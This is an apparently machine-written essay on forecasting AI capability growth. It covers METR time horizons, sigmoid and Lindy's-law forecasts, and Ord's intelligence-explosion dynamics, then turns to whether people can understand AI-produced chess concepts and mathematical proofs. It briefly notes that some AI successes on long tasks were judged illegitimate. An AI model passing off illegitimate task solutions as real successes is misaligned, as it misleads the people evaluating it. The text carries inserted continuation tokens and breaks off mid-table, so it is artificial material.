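In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks and estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days (METR, 2026). Growth has been faster since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time for that period as about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

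### A sigmoid with its bend in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, drew a different conclusion from METR's data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

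They also proposed a reason for a slowdown. A language model's base ability comes mainly from training on huge amounts of text, and in their view this had begun to plateau. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, then kept progress going from September 2024. Ge and colleagues multiplied the two:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + reasoning)

In this model, the base and reasoning terms each follow a sigmoid. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

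To compare the curves, they squared the gap between each system's measured horizon and the curve, and averaged the results.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid typically misses the horizon by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by about 18. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight for a weak system as for a strong one. An error of 5 minutes is trivial for GPT-5 but larger than GPT-4's entire horizon of about 4 minutes.

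The scores mean little, as the last row of the table shows. With the reasoning term set near zero, the two exponentials become a single exponential, so they should match or beat METR's curve. They score eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the combined curves to success on individual tasks, not to the horizon in minutes. They fitted only the single sigmoid to the quantity in the table. The researchers themselves call the comparison unfair.

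Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about products of sigmoids. Suppose k technologies each follow the curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and pass their inflection points one after another at an interval α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before any of the k technologies reaches its inflection, all of them grow exponentially and their product grows at a rate of about k. Each inflection removes one technology's contribution to that rate, so with four technologies it falls from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1, and finally towards 0. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

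The plateau in the theorem follows from assuming a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling. If inventors keep adding new ones, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, growth need not stop. The theorem also fits METR's data badly in one respect. A sigmoid's proportional growth rate falls from the start, so the proportional growth rate of a product of sigmoids must fall too, but the horizon has grown faster since 2023. The fitted curve can speed up for a while because of the "1 +" in front of reasoning, which the theorem omits.

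Ge and colleagues wanted to show only that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and their combined curves had more parameters than METR's. They also assumed that base ability and reasoning multiply, and left out other sources of progress. They wrote that people with knowledge of the field would have to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning would come.

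### What the next systems scored

The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to 12 hours in March after finding a mistake in its statistical model.

The single sigmoid has a ceiling of at most about 4 hours 34 minutes, twice GPT-5's horizon, because GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, when the curve was already above half its ceiling. The new system's horizon was more than two and a half times that ceiling.

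The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and in a note of 20 March, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of analysing the results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon of recent systems |
|---|---|
| A different shape for the success curve | up to 35% lower |
| Only tasks that are not public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
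| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| A correction for errors in the task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

Even reducing the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 60% would leave it at 4.8 hours, so no single change brings it under the sigmoid's ceiling, though several together might. METR also found that better performance on easy tasks can lower the estimate. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

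METR's original trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives about four hours for February 2026. The curve combining base ability and reasoning was close to METR's trend at that date, so it was too low as well. Measured growth had sped up while forecasters disagreed about whether it was slowing down.

### A test that runs out of hard tasks

In May 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, this was the first system with a horizon above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR does not give precise estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, so the results are least reliable for the longest tasks, which are also the fewest.

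The chart ends there. METR's page lists several later systems, including GPT-5.5, without time horizons. The inflection that Ge and colleagues expected in June 2026 therefore can't be checked against the measure they used to predict it.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's model assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty depends on length, and their curves predicted unseen results better than METR's on all 12 scores they used. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A system whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though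 METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements.

They didn't challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. But they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same relationship between length and difficulty. If 100-hour tasks were barely harder than 30-hour ones, the horizon would jump with little gain in ability. If they were much harder, the horizon would stall while ability kept rising.

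One of their charts suggests how to tell a real plateau from an exhausted test. It shows the chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, for systems in order of release. If ability levelled off, success on 4-hour tasks, for example, would stop rising while systems still failed many of them. If the test were exhausted, success would be high even on the longest tasks, and nobody could tell at what length it fell to one half. METR stopped giving figures because its test was exhausted.

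### Expecting a trend to last as long again

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander gives the Pennsylvania sigmoid first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Official forecasters take second place for predicting year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, while installations kept growing. United Nations forecasters take third for repeatedly expecting falling birth rates to flatten out.

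Alexander argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives the growth or admit ignorance. A model would have to cover factors such as data centre construction and the pace at which algorithms improve. For forecasters who are completely ignorant of these factors, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In his example, someone who knows only that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour, but an eruption within the hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago.

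He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, and puts the chance that the trend ends within two more years at 22%. This figure follows from his assumption that the present is equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life. The trend ends within two years only if it is already in the last two-ninths of its life, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, the chance that the trend lasts at least x more years is 7/(7 + x).

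That formula gives a 50% chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 63. The chance of it lasting much longer falls so slowly that the mean is infinite. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is true of the median but not the mean. Squaring 7/(7 + x) gives a related distribution with a mean of seven further years, but its median is only 2.9 years, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 40%.

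The choice of starting date matters even more.

| Trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% |
| Large-scale AI training, from 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| AI progress since 2017, which Alexander also mentions | 9 years | 18% |
| Kurzweil's chain of computing technologies, from 1890 | 136 years | 1.5% |

Lindy's law gives no way to choose among these. It also assumes that people look at a trend at a random moment, but they argue most about trends that have become spectacular, which may happen at a typical point in a trend's life. Sandberg and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to the height of a curve, because a logistic curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top and is least likely to be found halfway up. They allow it, with caution, for estimating the date of the inflection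 if the starting date is known.

Few people are completely ignorant about AI either. For example, the limit on spending in Kurzweil's model also applies to AI developers, which is a reason to expect some slowing however long the trend has lasted. A trend can also end because growth speeds up, as arguably happened to the seven-month doubling time around 2023.

Ge and colleagues suggested a mechanism, so they met part of Alexander's demand in advance. But they took the ceilings on base ability and reasoning from the fitted curve rather than from any knowledge of training AI systems.

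Even if Lindy's law gave the right date for the plateau, the plateau's height would remain very uncertain. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in seven years, from 12 hours to roughly 25 working years. If it doubled every 129 days, it would grow about 900,000-fold over the same period.

### The time each round of improvement takes

A model of the process that drives growth can avoid some of these problems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord studies the case in which AI systems help to build their successors. He starts from equations that, like the hyperbola, reach infinity at a finite date. Like Sandberg, he takes this as a sign that the equations must stop describing the real process before then.

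Ord adds that such an equation may still be useful, since it can cover a vast range of capability even if it fits for only a short time. A quantity following a hyperbola that reaches infinity in four years will have grown to a thousand times its starting value when a day and a half remains. Even if the equation fails then, it has described a thousandfold rise. An exponential fitted to the first two years, when the quantity only doubled, would have missed almost all of that rise.

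But improvement comes in rounds, because a laboratory has to design, train and test one system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Rewriting the software around an existing AI model might take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. If rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any date, and because each adds a finite amount, the total improvement by that date is also finite.

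Yudkowsky assumed in 1997 that each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The next table uses this assumption, but starts with a doubling that takes 24 months, and compares the result with a case in which no doubling can take less than a month.

| Months elapsed | Research speed with no minimum | Research speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
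| 48 | infinite | 64 |
| 60 | – | about 260,000 |

The minimum turns the singularity into ordinary exponential growth, though at a rate of about 4,000-fold a year.

Ord proves that a singularity in rounds requires the durations of the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to an infinite amount. Even extraordinary gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In one of his examples, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2 to the power of A. There is no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. In another, a singularity does occur because the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, even though it adds only 1/n to capability.

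However, whether a growth process has a mathematical singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Starting from a capability of 1, the process without a singularity passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. The process with a singularity takes about a century to reach it and gains only about 2 in capability in the first two years. Ord warns that AI research running at ten times its present speed would be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changed.

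Ord thinks growth could plausibly pass through several phases. It would be exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI takes over and the rounds of research get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, and finally it would level off in a logistic plateau. A curve fitted to any one phase would mispredict the next. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, since the outcome depends on how the process behaves later.

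An intelligence explosion could level off well below the limits of physics. Progress might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or because there is too little data on skills that people rarely write down. It might also stop earlier because of weaknesses in the system that started the process. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels of capability, some perhaps within human understanding.

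Ord also doubts that METR's measure could show an explosion of general intelligence. A system that made no mistakes on the kind of tasks METR uses would have an infinite horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might do the same work with far less computing power.

### Counting AI systems instead of testing them

Jin, Ni and colleagues used a longer history in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025). They modelled AI since 1950 as the sum of three waves, each with its own logistic curve, whereas Ge and colleagues multiplied their curves. In their model, the current wave, deep learning, grew fastest in mid-2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough started another wave. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

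Their curve very closely fits the cumulative number of well-known AI systems up to 2023, a total in which a program from the 1950s and GPT-4 each count as one. The researchers checked their result against the number of AI papers and found a similar peak, but neither number measures what AI can do. The number of systems could level off while each new one was far more capable than the last, or keep rising while capability did not improve.

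Even as a forecast of the count alone, this forecast resembles the failed ones that Sandberg and colleagues collected. The data end in 2023, and the fitted curve has its inflection in 2024. The forecast for 2040 is about twice the 2023 level, which is where a logistic fit tends to put the ceiling when the data contain little information about it. Separate fits for systems from universities, industry and collaborations between the two put the fastest growth in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively. All three dates are earlier than the 2024 date for the total, so the date depends heavily on which systems are counted.

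### Measures still in use in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) avoids the main weakness of Ge and colleagues' comparison. For each of four measures, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and scored them on how well they predicted the results of later systems. The measures included METR's horizon and Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale.

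Three of the four measures had sped up. A pair of straight lines was the best description, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, but two could have bent downwards if progress had slowed markedly.

The speedup may not be general. The three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which gives systems only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools.

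Pretraining loss is another measure of progress, and it has no shortage of hard questions. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average error. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that the loss explains much of the progress in AI. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would reduce it by more than the four years before February 2026 did.

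*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary research took effect at once, and the company had plenty of unused computing power to apply it. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, whereas the fast decline should continue if AI is speeding up the research itself. A few months of data are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

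Epoch AI's index shows no similar break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in a note of 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Loss must eventually flatten, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a programmer will type next. It might also flatten because people decide it should. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits and not pass each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their systems. No curve fitted to past data could predict that kind of plateau. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.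 *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. On a chart of loss alone, the eleven months between their releases would look like a plateau.

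## Whether people can follow results beyond their own reach

METR's time horizon and pretraining loss don't measure how well people understand what AI systems produce. Philosophers were debating the limits of human understanding long before they could use AI to test their ideas. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't. He has often compared people to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Practice doesn't help, because a rat can't form the idea of a prime. Chomsky saw no reason why the human brain, also a product of biology, shouldn't have similar limits.

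In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains experience, but argued that people cannot observe this property by looking inward, which reveals only experiences, or by studying the brain, which reveals only tissue and signals. He also thought scientists could not infer it from what they observe in the brain, because they would introduce only concepts that help to explain physical data, and would never need consciousness for that. He thought another kind of mind might find the property obvious.

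The last step is the weakest, since nobody can list in advance the concepts scientists will come up with. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also questioned the comparison with animals, because a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This weakens the analogy but doesn't show that every question people can ask has an answer they can follow. For example, an eight-year-old can ask whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the answer may require mathematics the child will never learn.

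*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) notes McGinn's claim that the link between brain and mind strikes people as "miraculous, eerie, even faintly comic", and that a solution should remove this feeling. But a correct theory may never feel natural. Physicists follow and use quantum mechanics every day, and few would say they can picture what it describes. McGinn may therefore have shown at most that people will never grasp the answer intuitively. They might still be able to follow an explanation of it.

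### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood at all. Part of his argument comes from computing. Early calculating machines could each do a few kinds of sum, but any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs. Deutsch thinks human thought crossed a similar threshold and rats never did. Beyond it, minds differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools. (Hanson and Sullivan had answered Vinge's comparison with goldfish in much the same way.)

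Deutsch also argued that mysteries of Chomsky's kind are no better than magic, because if something beyond explanation affected the world people live in, their explanations of that world would fail too. This is a good objection to the idea of a realm that nobody could ever explain, but it is less effective against McGinn, who thought consciousness had a natural explanation beyond human reach.

A person can carry out every step of another mind's reasoning without understanding it. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand. That person could give perfect answers for years without learning what any of them meant. Deutsch distinguishes explaining from following rules and expects people to create the explanation for themselves, but he sets no limit on how long that might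 take.

Some explanations may be too long for people to follow. In mathematics, some short statements have only enormously long proofs, because no formula can set an upper limit on the length of a provable statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement of arithmetic has a proof by checking every text up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement.

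People take in language at about 40 bits a second, so someone who read for 16 hours a day for 70 years would take in about seven gigabytes. An explanation that nobody could shorten below that would be more than one unaided person could take in, even if every sentence in it were simple. Deutsch answers that people can add memory and speed, eventually to their own brains. That may be true, but his claim is then about people with those additions, and technology could still level off at a point that nobody now alive could understand.

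### Faster minds and better ones

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished, much as Vinge did, between speed superintelligence, which is merely faster than human thought, and quality superintelligence, which is better at thinking. (A third kind, collective superintelligence, consists of many lesser minds working together.) A human-like mind running 10,000 times faster could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. People could follow any one of its theses, but reading a day of its thoughts at human speed would take 27 years.

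Bostrom's evidence for differences in quality comes partly from animals and partly from people with specific deficits. For example, some highly intelligent people can't recognise a tune, which suggests that ordinary musical ability depends on specialised brain circuits as well as general intelligence. There may be other useful circuits that no human has. However, someone who can't recognise a tune can still study harmony and follow an explanation of why one chord leads to another. Lacking a talent is therefore better evidence that a person can't grasp something intuitively than that they can't follow an explanation of it.

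He also argued that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so in the long run all of them can reach the same results indirectly. Deutsch's universality supports this. It implies that people could build a machine that solves a problem they can't solve themselves, but not that they would understand the solution.

### Chess concepts from a machine

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find out whether the best human players could learn something from that experience. (The journal *PNAS* published a later version in 2025.)

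AlphaZero's network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions. They also required it to fit AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players, as a sign that it was new to people.

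Four grandmasters then took part in three rounds. In the first, they chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations. In the third, they faced new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves, with their shares of positions rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

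Each round had only 12 to 16 positions, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra position. If practice had no effect and each grandmaster was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the gains may also have come from a slightly easier third round or from the players getting used to the format.

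Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. Their results support this for the concepts they taught. But they had already discarded the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, which are the ones most likely to be beyond people too. The grandmasters learned from examples, with no explanation of the concepts in words. They got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves and perhaps developed some feel for them, but the experiment did not test whether they could explain why the moves were good.

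### The four-colour theorem

The standard form of explanation in mathematics is the proof, and people have had fifty years to get used to proofs that nobody can check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced one, showing that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

Appel and Haken's strategy is easy to follow. If some maps need five colours, one of them must have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it can't contain any of them, because replacing the arrangement with a smaller one would give a smaller map that also needs five colours. Therefore no map needs five colours. Checking the arrangements took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

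In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements, still too many to check without a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the whole argument with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. People understand why the method works, and a machine has confirmed that it does, but nobody can explain why all 633 cases work beyond showing that each one does. There may be no shorter explanation, in which case the theorem is a small example of something people can follow in outline but not in full.

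### What experts made of the AI proofs of 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. They could hardly have done that without understanding at least the central idea.

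The largest test came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 377 results in 722 papers. One of the results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all have real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that their real parts stay at least a fixed distance below 1, and OpenAI's proof showed that none is greater than 7/8. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the full hypothesis would limit the error in the standard estimate of that number to about 10²⁰, while the new result limits it to about 10³⁵.

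Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had worked out the main ideas of this proof within 13 days. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one combined known ideas in what Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called "a surprising synthesis". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were among those studying it, had also pioneered some of its techniques, so this was close to the best case for human readers.

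Other mathematicians soon built on the result, but that doesn't always show that they understood it. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reworks the argument in detail to get stronger bounds. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also extends it, but its author used AI to read and understand the original paper and did not verify the original proofs. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 result without examining the proof. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gave another proof. Its author supplied the idea, an AI model wrote a first version, and the author improved it. Counting the papers that use an AI result therefore overstates how many people can explain it.

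The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the same release, was much harder to read. Suppose a thousand people must each wear one of ten colours. Each rule concerns two people, and the first person's colour determines the second's. If everyone can obey all the rules, a solution is easy to find, because one person's choice determines the rest and there are only ten choices to try. If only 99% of the rules can hold at once, this method no longer works. In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, distinguishing such a case from one where at most 1% of the rules can hold is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

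In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote a day after the release that there were almost no proofs among them that any human apparently understood yet. He quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She asked a chatbot what the construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

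Later in October, *What the Machine Invented* (2026) at least identified the new part of the proof, an unfamiliar way of encoding values on which the proof depends. A certain kind of random disturbance rarely changes how a correct encoding reads, and any encoding that survives the disturbance must have a structure to which a known theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra applies. The strangest part of the proof therefore fits into a framework that specialists already knew. Knowing what the encoding does is a good start on an explanation, but it doesn't explain why anyone would think of building it that way.

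Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge released it only as code for the proof assistant Lean, without an ordinary paper. The code is 17.4 million lines long. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that mathematicians would need years to reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves.

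Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version of the proof is 60,000 pages long. Alpöge had first said 250,000, which he later called a joke. At ten pages every working day, one mathematician would need 24 years to read it. But the proof's length is a poor guide to how hard the idea is, because Alpöge had not tried to shorten it and suspected that most of it was unnecessary. A separate proof by a human author, announced the same day, takes fewer than 1,000 pages. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this proof is still under review and that readers have reported several problems.

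### What a machine check leaves out

The day after Alpöge's announcement, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step of the Riemann proof was valid. Nobody had to read its 17.4 million lines, but people did have to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it. This is because Lean can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians care about.

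In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs a large library of Lean proofs, said that some of the formal statements in OpenAI's October release appeared weaker than the claims in the papers. OpenAI said it had formal proofs for about 42% of the papers. It had to withdraw three of the other papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign. Aaronson noted on 20 November that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without Lean certificates but none that had one, so a Lean certificate is good evidence that a result is true.

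Checking that a proof is correct is no evidence that anyone understands the result, even when a person does the checking. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example from his student days. In 1985 his adviser gave him a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, and Fortnow spent many hours confirming every step. When the adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow had nothing to say. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous human proofs and trusted the people who had read them.

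In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that trust of this kind should remain optional. They think an intelligible proof is distinctive because a reader can in principle check it alone and so doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. A formal proof partly meets this standard, since anyone with a computer can run the check again. But that person must trust the checking software, and learns that the theorem is true without learning why.

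An engineer doesn't need to understand a machine-checked proof to build safely on the theorem. But a person needs to know why the proof works to adapt it to a slightly different problem or to notice that the same idea would work elsewhere. Without that understanding, they have to go back to the machine each time.

### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal made this concern public on 11 September 2026, before the October release. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accepted that AI could solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea, until a student could follow it in a textbook.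 The medallists feared that if solutions came rapidly, there would be no time for this work and nobody willing to do it.

The mathematician and AI researcher Timothy Nguyen replied that people's notion of understanding has changed before. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades, runs to thousands of pages, and is too large for any one mathematician to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way. The comparison is fair, but each part of the classification had at least one author who understood it when they wrote it, whereas people may have to work out every part of an AI proof afterwards.

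In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests rewarding mathematicians for a "motivated explanation", one that makes the steps of an argument seem natural, much as the profession has rewarded the first proof of an open problem. This could lead more people to explain proofs, though it wouldn't make any particular proof easier to explain.

The amount of material is a problem even if each proof is within human reach. Suppose that a team of specialists needed 13 days for each of OpenAI's 377 results, as one did for the quasi-Riemann proof. One team would take more than 13 years, and thirty teams would take over five months. By then there could easily be several more releases of the same size, and people would fall further behind.

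### Why results slightly out of reach can't settle the question

Chomsky, McGinn and Deutsch would all expect people to be able to follow results slightly beyond what they could have found themselves, as students do every day. The philosophers disagree about results much further away, so a success with chess concepts or the quasi-Riemann proof fits all their theories. The proofs that nobody can yet explain also fit all of them, because a few weeks of failure may mean that an idea is beyond human understanding, or only that the proof is badly written or that few people have tried to follow it.

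Mathematics is also an unusually favourable test. People posed the problems that the AI systems solved, using concepts that people had developed, and each step of a formal proof is simple enough for a person to check. Most technology comes with nothing comparable to a proof. A neural network may predict how a drug will behave without containing any chain of reasons, much like the superhuman intuition that Vinge imagined. On the other hand, developers built the AI systems behind these proofs to solve problems, and put much less effort into making the answers readable. Systems built to teach might produce answers that are far easier to follow.

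Better teaching by machines could also make it harder to tell whether people have understood a result. Moshkovitz could judge a chatbot's summary of the unique games proof because she already knew the field. Someone who knew less about it could read a clear but mistaken explanation and feel they had understood just as well. Checking whether they had would require asking them new questions to which someone else already knew the answers.

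Such questions could at least make the problem measurable. Researchers could record how long experts take before they can answer new questions about an AI result, and see whether that time grows as results move further from existing work. If it grew steadily, they could estimate the point at which following an explanation would take longer than a career. The only figures so far are 13 days for the main ideas of the quasi-Riemann proof and a guess of years for the Riemann proof, though that guess may depend mostly on how carelessly the proof was written.

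## How fast people and institutions adapt, measured since 2010

Alvin Toffler warned of future shock in 1970 but did not say how much change people can take. Researchers have since measured several speeds of adaptation, which vary too widely for a single number to describe a human limit. A person can learn a new tool in days or weeks, a company may need most of a year to change how it works, and countries have often taken decades to adopt an invention.

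### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review in *Neuron*, collects measurements of how fast people turn information into behaviour. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Random letters carry more bits each, but typists type them much more slowly.

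| Activity | Best or typical performance | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
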